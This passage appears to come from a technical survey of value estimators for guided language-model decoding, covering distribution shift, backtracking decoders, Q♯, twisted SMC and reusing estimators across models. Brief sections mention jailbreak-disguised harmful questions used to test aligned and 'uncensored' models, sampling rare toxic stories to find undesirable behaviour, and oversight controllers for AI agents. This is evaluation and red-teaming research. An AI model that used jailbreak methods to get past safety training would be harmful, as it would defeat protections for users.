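*Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) describes λ = 0 as the least noisy and most biased setting, and λ = 1 as unbiased but noisier. Several recent systems use λ = 1 for long reasoning. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) trains its value model on samples from a fixed policy, with full outcomes as targets, before improving the policy. *VAPO* (2025) adopts the same procedure and recommends λ = 1 for value targets because the influence of the final reward otherwise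 fades over long texts. With λ = 0.95, the final score contributes practically nothing directly to the target 1,000 tokens before the end, so the information has to pass through hundreds of intermediate estimates. *Le Critique* (2026) also uses full outcomes but notes that they can be noisy.

These three systems train the language model itself and use value estimates to assign credit to tokens. In guided decoding, *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* likewise trains on the rewards of complete responses, without backups. The value models in those systems learn from samples of the policy they evaluate, so the preference for full outcomes in long reasoning isn't evidence against using backups to correct for text from another writer.

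## Prefixes that guidance reaches and the base model rarely writes

An estimator trained on the base model's own samples learns the right quantity, but mainly at prefixes the base model tends to write. Guided decoding is meant to change what the model writes, so stronger guidance leads more often to prefixes that were rare in the training data. At those prefixes, the estimates depend on how the network generalises.

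Under Bayes' rule, we can work out how far guidance moves the text. If the values are exact, the guided model writes a prefix *s* in response to a prompt *x* with probability

p(s|x) × V(s) / V(x)

A prefix's value is at most 1, so guidance can make the prefix at most 1/V(x) times as common as it is under the base model. If the base model passes the oracle half the time, that limit is 2, and the base model's samples cover the guided text well. If it passes once in 1,000 attempts, some prefixes can become 1,000 times as common, and the estimator's average squared error on guided text can be up to 1,000 times its average on the base model's text.

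Blockwise guidance can move the text further from what the base model usually writes. Keeping the best of K blocks makes any one block at most K times as likely, but these factors multiply across blocks. With K = 6, a particular sequence of eight blocks can become up to 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, times as likely.

Errors in the estimates make this worse, because guidance favors prefixes whose estimated values are too high. Suppose the base model solves a hard problem twice in 1,000 attempts from almost any opening. It also writes an odd opening once in 1,000 responses, and that opening never leads to a solution. The estimator, trained on very few examples of this opening, gives it a value of 0.5. The mistake adds only 0.00025 to the average squared error on the base model's samples, so a test on those samples would hardly detect it. But under Bayes' rule, the guided model writes the odd opening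 20 percent of the time.

### Who starts the text and who finishes it

An obvious remedy is to train on the guided model's text, but this can change both the prefixes in the training data and the continuations used to label them. These two changes have different effects.

| Prefixes written by | Continuations written by | What the estimator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | The base model's value, at prefixes it often writes |
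| Guided model | Base model | The base model's value, at prefixes that guidance reaches |
| Guided model | Guided model | The guided model's value, at prefixes that guidance reaches |

The training prefixes determine where a value estimator is accurate, but what it estimates depends on which model writes the continuations. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* makes this distinction in its version of FUDGE's loss, which allows prefixes from any source but requires the base model to write the continuations.

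### Small errors repeated at every token

Guided decoding uses the estimator at every token, so small errors can add up, especially if the estimates are inconsistent, meaning that they don't satisfy the Bellman identity. For errors of up to a factor of δ over L tokens, Meng and colleagues proved that the KL divergence is at most (2L + 2) ln δ with inconsistent estimates and 2 ln δ with consistent ones. With δ = 1.1 and L = 100, these limits are 19.3 and 0.19.

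Consistent estimates cancel from one step to the next, so the probability of a whole response depends only on the estimates for the prompt and the finished text. Each can be off by a factor of δ, so the response's log-probability can be off by up to 2 ln δ. Without consistency, the decoder has to rescale the probabilities at each step by the average of the extensions' estimates, which may differ from the prefix's own estimate by a factor of up to δ². Over L steps, this can increase the error by as much as 2L ln δ.

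Both limits assume accurate estimates at *every* prefix, including those the base model almost never writes, and training on samples can't establish this. The odd opening in the example above has a true value of zero, so its estimate isn't within any factor of that value and neither limit applies. NADO's consistency penalty has the same weakness, because training computes it only at prefixes in the data.

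Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, give a simple example of errors adding up. A base model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and a text passes if it contains no *c*. The estimator is exact except when the last letter is *a*, when its values are slightly too high, here by ten percent. An ideal guided model would write *a* and *b* equally often, but this one writes *a* 52.4 percent of the time. The surplus of *a*'s is barely noticeable in a short text, but it grows in proportion to the text's length, while the random variation in their number grows only with the square root of the length.

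| Length of text | Total variation distance from the ideal model |
|---|---|
| 100 letters | 0.19 |
| 1,000 letters | 0.55 |
| 10,000 letters | 0.98 |

Every guided text in this example still passes, so the error affects only which passing texts the model writes. At 100 letters, the error is a KL divergence of about 0.11, well below Meng and colleagues' limit of 19.3.

In a second example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the errors do reduce the reward. The model writes a string of zeros and ones, and the reward is the share of ones. The estimator gives each prefix the value it had before its last digit was added. Every estimate is within a factor of two of the true value, but both candidates for the next digit get the same score. The guided model therefore writes ones 50 percent of the time, the same as without guidance, whereas exact values would give 73 percent.

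Consistent estimators avoid both failures. One way to guarantee consistency is to fine-tune a second language model and use the ratio of its probability for the text so far to the base model's. Averaging this ratio over the base model's next tokens gives the ratio for the current prefix. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this is why such implicit estimators seem to guide tokens better in practice than networks trained by regression, though they may be harder to learn.

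### Deleting tokens to undo mistakes

The one-step-behind estimator can't help choose the next digit, but it does show whether the previous one was good. A decoder could use this if it were able to delete tokens. Rohatgi and colleagues built such a decoder, called VGB, by generalising a method that Sinclair and Jerrum developed in 1989 for sampling solutions to counting problems. It works like this:

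1. Start with only the prompt.
2. With probability one half, do nothing in this step. (The proof needs this pause.)
3. Otherwise, give each possible next token *z* the weight p(z|s) × V̂(s+z), and give deleting the last token the weight V̂(s), where V̂ is the estimated value. Choose one of these moves in proportion to its weight.
4. After a fixed number of steps, return the text if it is complete. If not, start again.

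With exact values, the weights for adding a token sum to V(s), so the decoder deletes a token as often as it adds one. If the estimate for a prefix is too high, the decoder is more likely to delete the prefix's last token. Suppose a prefix has an estimate of 0.6 but the weights of its extensions sum to only 0.2. The decoder then deletes the last token with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75 percent, whenever it moves.

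This gives the right distribution because the process is a random walk on a tree of prefixes. Each link connects a prefix to one of its extensions and has a weight equal to the extension's base probability times its estimated value. The walk chooses among links in proportion to their weights, so in the long run it visits each prefix in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished text has only one link, and if the oracle scores finished texts, that link's weight is the text's base probability times its true score. Errors at unfinished prefixes slow the walk down but don't change the proportions among finished texts.

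Let L be the length of the response in tokens. Rohatgi and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.1) that if every estimate is within a constant factor of the truth, about L² steps bring the distribution of finished texts as close to the ideal as desired, ignoring logarithmic terms. Each run may end on an unfinished text, so the total can reach about L³ steps, although a modification reduces this to L². With that modification, a 1,000-token response takes about a million steps, compared with a thousand for ordinary decoding, which takes one step per token.

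The second theorem of Rohatgi and colleagues requires the ratio between estimated and true values, and its inverse, to be moderate on average over text from the ideal guided model, rather than requiring accuracy at every prefix. The guarantee is weaker, since the decoder only has to give typical texts from the ideal model a probability that isn't too much lower than their ideal probability. Rohatgi and colleagues also show that a small average relative error over the base model's text isn't sufficient for any efficient decoder. This is the strongest theoretical reason to think that testing an estimator on base-model samples isn't enough. The result concerns the worst case, where success can be extremely rare. If the base model often succeeds, its samples cover the text that the guided model writes.

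The experiments are small but mostly support the theory. With trained estimators on the a, b, c task, VGB stayed closer to the ideal distribution than tokenwise guidance, and its advantage increased with length. In another task, a small model completed strings of balanced brackets that began with 16 round brackets. This opening was unusual for the model because 80 percent of the brackets in its training strings were square. Two blockwise methods did not beat VGB on both accuracy and variety at any setting, even though their largest settings queried the base model about as often.

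Rohatgi and colleagues also had Qwen-2.5-0.5B write test cases for a Python function. The distribution of lengths among correct test cases was closer to the ideal with VGB (error 70, standard error about 8) than with tokenwise guidance (error 92, standard error about 7). The two methods produced about the same mix of object types and about the same number of distinct test cases. In practice, they stop the walk as soon as a text is complete, which saves time but can bias the results in ways the theorems don't cover. VGB still usually needs more computation than simpler methods.

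### Letting the guided model choose the prefixes

Backtracking makes better use of an imperfect estimator, while training on the prefixes that guidance reaches improves the estimator itself. The second approach comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert.

A program that learns to drive from recordings of a careful driver has few examples of how to get back into the lane, because the driver stays in it. If the program makes a mistake one percent of the time in familiar situations, but gets every step wrong after its first mistake, it averages about 37 mistakes in 100 steps, compared with one if it always recovered.

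DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, deals with this by letting the program drive. The expert labels each situation the program gets into with the right action, and the program trains again on the old and new data together. After a few rounds, the data includes the situations that the program's own mistakes lead to.

*Q♯* applies the same idea to guided decoding, with the base model in the expert's role. For each training text, the guided model writes up to a randomly chosen position, the base model writes the rest, and the oracle scores the result. That score is the label for the prefixes from the switch onwards. After each round, *Q♯* trains a new estimator on the data from all rounds so far. This sampling scheme is the middle row of the table above.

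The first round uses 16 solutions to each mathematics problem, all sampled from the base model. In validation tests, a second round raised accuracy from 82.3 to 83.5 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and from 67.4 to 68.5 percent on the harder MATH problems. Further rounds made no major difference. These gains are small, and the 1.2 points on GSM8K amount to only about nine validation problems. Because the second round also added data, the gains may come from better coverage or from the larger training set, and *Q♯* doesn't report what the same number of extra base-model samples would have achieved.

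How the labels were used mattered at least as much. Training only on the prefix at the switch, instead of on that prefix and all later ones, lowered accuracy after one round from 82.3 to 80.5 percent on GSM8K and from 67.4 to 64.5 percent on MATH.

*Q♯* also proves that its method converges to the best policy, provided the network can represent the true distribution of rewards. The proof uses a slightly different procedure that inserts a random token at the switch, so the data also covers tokens that neither model would choose. For yes/no rewards, the number of rounds needed still grows as the base model's chance of success falls. If the base model can't finish a promising prefix successfully, that prefix gets no positive labels, even if the data covers every prefix.

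### What the base model's continuations are for

For the usual objective, which trades reward against drift from the base model over whole responses, the labels should come from the base model's continuations, even though guidance continues after each token.

That objective is λE[r(y)] − KL(π‖p), where π and p are now distributions over complete responses *y*. The argument used earlier for single tokens gives the best distribution:

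π(y) = p(y) exp(λr(y)) / Z

To find the probability of the next token, we add up the probabilities of all responses that begin with a given prefix. Each is a base probability times exp(λr), so the sum is the prefix's base probability times the average of exp(λr) over the *base model's* continuations. The logarithm of this average is the soft value:

W(s) = log E[ exp(λ r(s+c)) ], with the continuation *c* drawn from the base model

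The best choice of next token is then

π(z|s) = p(z|s) exp( W(s+z) − W(s) )

exp(W) satisfies the Bellman identity exactly, so nothing needs rescaling here. The soft value also takes later guidance into account. W(s) is the highest score any policy can achieve from *s* onwards, where the score is λ times expected reward, minus the KL divergence from the base model. Averaging exp(λr) gives extra weight to the base model's rare good endings, which later guidance will make more common.

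Suppose the base model is equally likely to choose token A or token B. Its continuations after A receive a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, while its continuations after B always receive 0.2. The guidance strength is λ = 5.

| Rule | Weight of A | Weight of B | Chance of choosing A | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.15 |
| Expected reward, exp(λV) | 1.65 | 2.72 | 38% | 0.48 |
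| Soft value, exp(W) | 15.7 | 2.72 | 85% | 0.83 |

The weight of 15.7 is 0.1 × e⁵ + 0.9. The average rewards include the effect of continued guidance after the first token, which raises the chance of success after A from 10 to 94 percent under either rule. The expected-reward rule ranks B above A because it leaves out this later guidance. That ranking would be right if the base model had to finish alone.

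*Q♯* proves that stronger guidance doesn't fix this. In its example, one branch always gives a reward of 0.1 and the other gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.05. As λ grows, the expected-reward rule chooses the first branch almost every time and ends up with 0.1, while guidance by soft values chooses the second branch and ends up with 1.

For a yes/no oracle, learning the soft value requires no new training. The reward is 1 with probability V and 0 otherwise, so

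exp(W) = 1 + V (e^λ − 1)

An estimator of the ordinary value V is therefore enough, and only the decoding formula changes. The two rules also rank tokens the same way, so blockwise selection makes the same choices with either. With graded rewards, the rankings can differ, as they do for tokens A and B, and the average reward is no longer enough to calculate the soft value. So *Q♯* trains its network to predict the whole distribution of rewards, from which the decoder can calculate soft values for any λ.

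Even with a yes/no oracle, the formulas can give very different weights. At λ = 10, *Q♯*'s default strength, the expected-reward rule gives a token with a value of 0.9 a weight 55 times that of a token with a value of 0.5. Under the soft-value rule, the ratio is only 1.8. For tokens with values of 0.01 and 0.001, the ratio is 1.09 under the expected-reward rule and 9.6 under the soft-value rule. Soft values therefore guide more strongly where success is rare than where it is already likely, much as Bayes' rule does.

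The results on mathematics fit this. *Q♯* was slightly more accurate than expected-reward guidance and drifted much less from the base model. With Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, *Q♯* raised accuracy from 69.1 to 78.4 percent with a KL divergence from the base model of 2.65, while expected-reward guidance reached 77.8 percent with a divergence of 6.39. With Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, *Q♯* raised accuracy from 43.9 to 46.7 percent with a divergence of 8.7, while expected-reward guidance reached 45.3 percent with a divergence of 26.8.

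### Using guided samples without learning the guided model's value

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo also guides with averages over base-model continuations, but it gathers its data differently. The decoder writes K texts in parallel. In the simplest version, the base model adds one token to each text, and the decoder weights the text by its new estimate divided by its old one. The decoder then draws K texts from these in proportion to their weights, which tends to copy promising texts and drop poor ones. At the last token, the oracle's score replaces the estimate. Errors in the estimator therefore waste some of the K texts, but their effect on the result vanishes as K grows.

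*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* trains estimates called twists. If the score of a finished text is exp(λr), the logarithm of the ideal twist is the soft value. Training raises the twists at prefixes of text from the ideal guided model and lowers them at prefixes that the current twists make likely. The two effects balance when the current twists give every prefix its probability under the ideal guided model. That probability is proportional to the prefix's base probability times the average score over the base model's continuations, so the twists must be proportional to this average.

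Nobody can sample directly from the ideal guided model when success is rare, so the method samples complete texts using the current estimates as a guide. It weights each text by its base probability times its true score, divided by its guided probability. This resembles NADO's use of a partly trained estimator. Guidance produces more of the rare successes, and the weights correct for it so that the estimates still describe the base model's continuations.

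The goal of one test was to generate toxic stories with a 33-million-parameter children's story model, as a way to find rare undesirable behaviour. Under the strictest definition of toxicity, the base model could need hundreds of thousands of attempts to produce one. The method used learned twists to choose tokens, and it sampled almost exactly from the target distribution with far fewer attempts.

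In a milder version of the task, the KL divergence from the ideal guided model was 1.07 with contrastive training and 2.00 with FUDGE's loss. It was 0.47 against 0.77 for one-star product reviews, and 8.9 against 19.9 for filling in missing text. SIXO, which uses a different loss, did better still on missing text, at 7.4. The methods differ in both loss and training text, so these results show that the approach works, but not how much of the gain comes from better prefixes.

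### When the guided model also writes the endings

*Evolutionary Guided Decoding* takes the most direct approach to missing prefixes, which it calls Iterative Value Refinement. The first round is ordinary rollout labelling, in which the base model writes four responses to each prompt and a reward model scores them. In the second round, the guided model writes the responses, and the estimator trains on their scores. The paper argues that guided text is closer to what the best policy would write, so training on it makes the estimator more accurate where it matters.

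The dialogue results support this. The base model was Llama-3-8B, and the decoder kept the best of several candidate blocks at each stage. The average reward was about 2.7 with either FUDGE or Value Augmented Sampling, 2.8 after the first round, 3.1 after the second, and 3.15 after the third. More base-model samples probably would not have helped as much, since going from four to five responses per prompt in the first round helped only slightly. GPT-4 preferred the final method's replies to the base model's 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 64.9 percent for FUDGE and 68.5 percent for Value Augmented Sampling.

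On summaries of Reddit posts, the first round raised the average reward from the unguided model's 3.2 to 4.25, and the second raised it only to 4.3. The second gain may be small because summaries had at most 64 tokens, compared with 128 for replies, so guidance had less opportunity to move them into unfamiliar text.

The gain on dialogue may come from a change in the training labels as well as from coverage. In the second round, the guided model writes each response to the end, and the score of that response becomes the label for all its prefixes. The estimator therefore learns the guided model's value rather than the base model's value or the soft value. This is deliberate, since the paper defines its target as the expected reward when the best policy finishes the text.

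In the example with tokens A and B, the guided model succeeds 94 percent of the time after A. An estimator trained on the guided model's endings therefore gives A a value of 0.94, and the exponential rule turns this into a weight of 111 instead of 15.7. The decoder then chooses A 98 percent of the time, although the best trade-off is 85 percent. This happens because the expected reward under guidance includes the benefit of later guidance but not the drift it causes, while the soft value includes both.

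This overestimate may not matter for blockwise selection, because the decoder uses only the order of the scores and its selection rule doesn't penalise drift. The guided model's value ranks A above B, which is right if guidance continues, while the base model's value ranks B above A. Policy iteration, a standard method in reinforcement learning, repeatedly estimates the current policy's value and uses it to choose better actions. The gain from 2.8 to 3.1 could therefore come from better labels for this kind of decoder, from better coverage, or from both.

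The labels don't exactly match the decoder either. The second round's training text came from sampling with moderate guidance, whereas the tests kept only the highest-scoring blocks. The estimator therefore predicts how a model with weaker guidance than the tested decoder would finish the text.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by taking prefixes from the guided model and completing each one twice, once with the base model and once with the guided model. Training one estimator on each set of completions would keep the prefixes the same and vary only the model that completed them. *Q♯* used base-model completions and *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* used guided-model ones, but their tasks and decoders also differed, so their results can't be compared directly.

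Neither kind of ending helps with text that guidance can't reach. When *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* samples token by token, it scores only the base model's 20 most likely tokens, and when it samples in blocks, the base model generates the blocks. The paper acknowledges that the method therefore can't find good responses that are entirely outside what the base model typically writes. Each extra round also requires new guided samples and more training, so total training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

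## Using a value estimator with a different model

Developers often replace language models. Repeating rollout labelling for every new model can mean generating millions of texts, so it would be convenient to keep the old estimator. Yang and Klein listed this as an advantage of FUDGE, saying the base model can be "freely swapped out" for any other that splits text into the same tokens. Blockwise guidance doesn't need matching tokens, since software can convert a finished block to plain text and split it into the estimator's tokens.

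The harder problem is that the old estimator has learned the old model's values. *Learning to Decode for Future Success* (2017), an early work on value-guided decoding, distinguished between training an estimator on a model's outputs, which ties it to that model, and training it on a dataset's text, which makes it independent of the model. But an estimator trained on a dataset still predicts the endings of the dataset's writers rather than the new model's.

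### Transfers that worked

Mudgal and colleagues wanted to know how often a company would have to retrain its value estimator if its base model kept changing. They took CD-Q estimators trained for PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, and used them unchanged to try to make PaLM 2-S's responses longer and PaLM 2-XS's more helpful and harmless. In both cases, the tradeoff between reward and drift from the base model was about as good as with best-of-K.

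They also guided a version of PaLM 2-XXS that they had fine-tuned with DPO, a method that trains a model's weights directly on pairs of better and worse responses. The estimator had not been trained on this version's text. With K = 8, the combination did about as well as guiding the original model with K = 32. With K = 4, it matched best-of-K on the fine-tuned model at the same K.

*Evolutionary Guided Decoding* trained an estimator on samples from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, then used it to select blocks for a smaller and a larger Llama model as well.

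| Steered model | Reward, unguided | Reward, guided | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | −7.71 | 3.78 | 11.49 |
| 3 billion (wrote the training text) | 1.56 | 13.34 | 11.78 |
| 8 billion | 7.67 | 20.42 | 12.75 |

These are large gains. With guidance, the 3-billion model scored well above the unguided 8-billion one.

### The missing comparison

Neither paper's tests included an estimator trained on the new model's own samples. The results therefore show that an estimator trained on another model's samples is better than none, but not how much worse it is than one trained on the new model's.

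A simple model of blockwise guidance shows how much such a test can miss. Suppose the true values of the candidate blocks follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the estimates have a correlation of ρ with them. If both are jointly normal, picking the highest-scoring of K blocks raises the expected value by

gain = ρ × σ × m_K

where m_K is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.42 for K = 8 and 2.07 for K = 32. Say a matched estimator has a correlation of 0.7 and a borrowed one 0.5. With K = 8, they gain 1.00σ and 0.71σ. Both clearly beat no guidance, but the borrowed estimator loses 29 percent of the possible gain, and it needs about four times as many candidates to catch up.

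In the Llama results, the model that wrote the estimator's training text didn't gain the most, which would be surprising if borrowing an estimator were very harmful. But the gain also depends on how much the candidates differ in value (σ), which varies between base models. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Merge and Guide* that some base models are easier to steer than others and that each goal calls for its own base model. They build one for each mix of goals by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned models. Similarly, *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* reports that guidance brought Llama 3 models without instruction training up to the level of the instruction-tuned versions on safety, but not on helpfulness or honesty, apparently because the untuned models' text wasn't fluent enough.

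Comparing the estimator with best-of-K is a stricter test than comparing it with no guidance, but it doesn't replace the missing control either. In the helpfulness and harmlessness test, the estimator did worse than best-of-K on the model it was trained for but matched it on PaLM 2-XS. The estimator is unlikely to have become better on a model it wasn't trained for, so the gap between it and best-of-K probably also depends on the base model.

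Response length is also an easy goal to transfer between models. A response ends when the model writes an end marker, so even a simple rule that rejects blocks containing one would lengthen any model's responses.

### Two models and two estimators

One experiment in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* does have the right control. The paper trained one estimator for each of two models and tried both estimators on both models. The models were the standard instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, which the paper calls aligned, and an "uncensored" version, which it calls unaligned. The test used 200 harmful questions disguised by various jailbreak methods, and a separate classifier judged whether each response was safe.

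| Steered model | Unguided | With its own estimator | With the other model's estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 92.87% | 96.14% | 97.48% |
| Unaligned | 65.27% | 86.17% | 81.04% |

The aligned model did 1.3 points better with the borrowed estimator, a difference of fewer than three of the 200 questions. The unaligned model did 5.1 points better with its own estimator, or about ten questions. If the two results for the unaligned model came from separate sets of 200 questions, the standard error of their difference would be about 3.7 points. It is probably smaller, because the paper tested both estimators on the same questions and repeated its experiments with five random seeds. The result is still only moderate evidence that borrowing an estimator hurts performance.

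The unaligned model's estimator did better on both models, so it may be the better estimator. Averaging over the two models separates this from the effect of matching. The models were safe 91.2 percent of the time with their own estimators and 89.3 percent with each other's. Matching raised the safety rate by about two points on average, much less than guidance itself did.

The paper suggests that the unaligned model's estimator was better because that model's responses are more varied. The number of failures may also matter. The paper usually samples four responses per question, which would give 19,200 responses to the 4,800 training questions. At the unguided rates in the table, about 1,400 of the aligned model's responses would be unsafe, compared with about 6,700 of the unaligned model's. An estimator trained on few unsafe responses has trouble learning which openings lead to them. *Value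 Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) reports that estimators for automated safety audits can learn from a smaller model's conversations, which is useful when the audited model rarely shows the behaviour in question.

The aligned model's estimator may have a different problem on the unaligned model. When a response starts by agreeing to a harmful request, the aligned model may still change course and refuse, while the unaligned one usually continues. An estimator trained on the aligned model's endings would therefore rate such starts as safer than they are for the unaligned model. The unaligned model's estimator would make the opposite error on the aligned model, expecting it to continue when it would have refused. That error does less damage because the estimator still steers decoding away from risky starts. This would explain why borrowing the other model's estimator hurt only one of the models,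 but the paper doesn't test it.

*Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) also found little loss in a controlled comparison in a related field, the study of controllers that oversee AI agents. On all four benchmarks, controllers trained on another model's records came within 0.05 of matched ones in regret, a measure of how far decisions fall short of the best available. Repeated tasks may have made the transfer easier.

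### When borrowed values should work

A value estimator trained on one model's samples is most likely to work with another model when the score depends mainly on text already written, as with insults and toxicity. It should also work better with long blocks, because they leave less text for the two models to complete differently.

Reusing the old model's value estimator is also harmless when the new model is better or worse than the old one, as long as it ranks the candidates the same way. In this made-up example, two new models are both more capable than the old one.

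| Candidate | Value under the old model | Under new model 1 | Under new model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

For new model 1, a decoder that picks the best block still correctly chooses B, but tokenwise guidance would favour B too strongly. Under Bayes' rule, the old values favour B by a factor of 2.5, when the right factor is 1.33. Under the exponential rule with λ = 5, they favour B by a factor of 4.5, when the right factor is 2.7. For new model 2, every rule favours the wrong candidate. The transfers to other Llama models and to the DPO-tuned model all used blockwise selection, so they didn't test whether the size of the values carries over.

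A value estimator trained on one model's samples should also work with another model if the two continue texts in similar ways. If switching models changes no value by more than ε, any two candidates whose values differ by more than 2ε keep their order. By the per-token limit derived earlier, ε is at most 0.2 when the average distance between the models is 0.01 per token and 20 tokens remain.

For longer texts, similarity between the models does little to guarantee that the estimator will work. DPO had moved PaLM 2-XXS by a KL divergence of about 2.5, which allows a total variation distance of up to 0.96 between the responses of the original and DPO-trained models, close to the maximum of 1. The estimator probably kept working because DPO trained the model for the same goal, which may have raised the values of most prefixes without changing their order much.

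Mismatch may also be hard to detect because even matched estimators often rank candidates poorly. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics problems. They sampled several candidate segments for each problem, completed each segment repeatedly to measure its true value, and counted how often an estimator scored the best candidate highest. They did this for a conventional estimator, which outputs a single number directly, and for one that writes out its reasoning first.

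| Candidates | Random choice | Conventional estimator | Reasoning estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 71% |
| 4 | 25% | 39% | 49% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20% | 33% |

Both estimators were trained on the outcomes of the model's own responses. If such an estimator picks the better of two candidates only 60 percent of the time, one trained on another model's responses can't do much worse, since guessing would be right half the time. As estimators improve, mismatch could account for a larger share of the remaining error.

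### Small estimators for large models

A small estimator isn't necessarily a poor choice for a larger model, provided it is trained on that model's own samples. Shan and colleagues trained conventional estimators with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on samples from the same 8-billion-parameter model, and the estimators' errors were very similar.

*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* used a 4-billion-parameter value model to guide Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and a 3-billion-parameter value model to guide an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Guidance worked well in both families. But the value models were trained on existing datasets, so the experiments tested whether a small estimator can guide a larger model, not whether an estimator trained on one model's own samples can guide another model.

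The method guides only the tokens where the base model is most uncertain, measured by the entropy of its next-token probabilities. With value models the same size as the base model, guiding 20 to 80 percent of tokens usually gave the best results. With smaller value models, the best share was often lower. It is sensible to use a less reliable estimator only for the most important choices, and this may also limit the harm from using an estimator trained on a different model's samples.

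*W2S-AlignTree* (2025) deliberately borrows its values from a small model. It takes a small model before and after alignment training and guides a large model with

V_proxy(s) = log[ P_tuned(s|x) / P_untuned(s|x) ]

where *x* is the prompt and P(s|x) is the probability of the response so far. If the training had found the exact best trade-off between reward and drift, this ratio would equal W(s) − W(x), where W is the soft value under the *untuned small model's* endings. The formula for the best next token gives this result when we multiply it over the tokens written so far. The large model therefore follows the small model's values, and the method works to the extent that both models' endings rank prefixes alike.

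### Estimators that take the policy as an input

We could avoid retraining an estimator for each model by giving it an extra input that identifies the model that will finish the text. It would then learn a function of both the prefix and the policy, which here is that model. Reinforcement learning researchers tried this before it was used with language models. *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2025) describes Policy Evaluation Networks, a 2020 method that represents a policy by how it behaves in a fixed set of test situations.

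*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a value estimator for language models that takes as input both the unfinished text and the policy's sample answers to unrelated questions. The estimator is trained on responses from many models, then frozen and used to train other models. The results match or beat those of standard methods, but the training methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate what the sample answers contribute.

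Huang and colleagues justify a single shared estimator partly by arguing that rewards in open-ended tasks are "largely policy-invariant", because the same answer earns the same reward whichever model writes it. This is true of finished answers, but the expected reward of an unfinished answer depends on which model completes it, which is presumably why the estimator needs the base model's own samples.

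Shan and colleagues use a prompt that tells the estimator the policy model's size and average success rate, and instruct it to infer the model's abilities from the partial solution. They measured the squared error of the value estimates with and without this information.

| Estimator | Without the description | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no special training | 0.164 | 0.129 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to imitate GPT-5's reasoning | 0.164 | 0.137 |
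| The same, then trained on real outcomes | 0.058 | 0.051 |

The description helped every time, but training on the outcomes of the model's own responses helped much more. GPT-5 could probably solve many of these problems itself, but it was poor at predicting whether a particular weaker model could solve them. A lower squared error doesn't necessarily mean better guidance, since knowing the average success rate may only shift all the estimates by the same amount.

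Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *V₀*, ran into this problem during training. Their estimator takes 256 past questions, with a record of whether the model got each one right, and predicts the model's success on a new question. It could reduce its training loss by learning which models are strong and ignoring the new question. To prevent this, they added a loss that compares questions answered by the same model, so the model's overall strength cancels out.

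On questions kept out of training, *V₀* ranked a question the model could usually solve above one it usually couldn't about 70 percent of the time. A conventional value model, retrained repeatedly as the model changed, did so 51 to 56 percent of the time, close to chance. *V₀* also remained accurate on a model architecture absent from its training data. But it predicts success from the prompt alone, and Zhang, Yao and colleagues leave predictions for unfinished responses to future work. Guided decoding needs those predictions to distinguish between continuations of the same prompt, which is probably harder than distinguishing between questions.

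Other estimators get information about the policy more directly. *Le Critique* gives its value function the model's other responses to the same prompt, with their rewards. This is practical in training, which generates several responses per prompt anyway, but guided decoding would require generating complete responses before starting the guided one. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) estimates value from the internal states of the model being trained. These states may contain information about how the model will continue, but an estimator that reads them can't simply be attached to a different model, whose states have a different format.

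A developer can check an estimator trained on another model's samples with far fewer rollouts than it takes to train a new one. In a test based on Shan and colleagues' ranking test, the new model could write two candidate blocks for each of 200 prompts and finish each block 16 times. That takes 6,400 rollouts, compared with the 2.8 million labelled texts that Wang and colleagues used to train their estimator for mathematics. Comparing the estimator's ranking of the blocks with the ranking from the rollouts tests whether it can tell which block the new model is more likely to finish well.

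## Step verifiers for mathematical reasoning

The value of a partial mathematical solution depends heavily on which model finishes it, as in the earlier example of the half-finished equation. Final answers in mathematics are also easy to check, because a program can compare them with the known answers.

A step verifier, or process reward model, scores a partial solution after each step, which is usually a line or a short paragraph. Developers use step verifiers to guide a search, choose among finished solutions, supply rewards when training a model, and find mistakes. The best training labels for one use may be poor for another.

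### Correct steps and promising steps

A label can record whether a step is correct, or how often a particular model reaches the right answer from there. A person or a language model can judge correctness by reading the solution. Measuring the success rate takes rollouts. Here is a made-up example with two models:

| Last step written | Correct? | Strong model succeeds | Weak model succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
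| Sets up an easy sum | Yes | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Sets up a hard integral | Yes | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Makes a sign error | No | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The strong model sometimes notices the sign error and fixes it. A step's correctness depends only on the written text, so it is the same for both models, but its value is the success rate after that step, which depends on the model that continues. A search based only on correctness would rate the sum and the integral equally, although the weak model fails nine times in ten after the integral.

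If a verifier trained on correctness labels works badly on a new model, the model may write steps unlike those in the training data, or correctness may be the wrong thing to measure. The bias derived earlier can't be the cause, because it comes from the endings of the training texts, and a correctness label doesn't depend on any ending.

### Labelling steps with rollouts

Labelling steps by hand is slow and expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the human labels with rollouts:

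1. Sample solutions to problems with known answers and split them into steps.
2. From the end of each step, have a model called the completer write N endings.
3. Compare each ending's final answer with the known answer.
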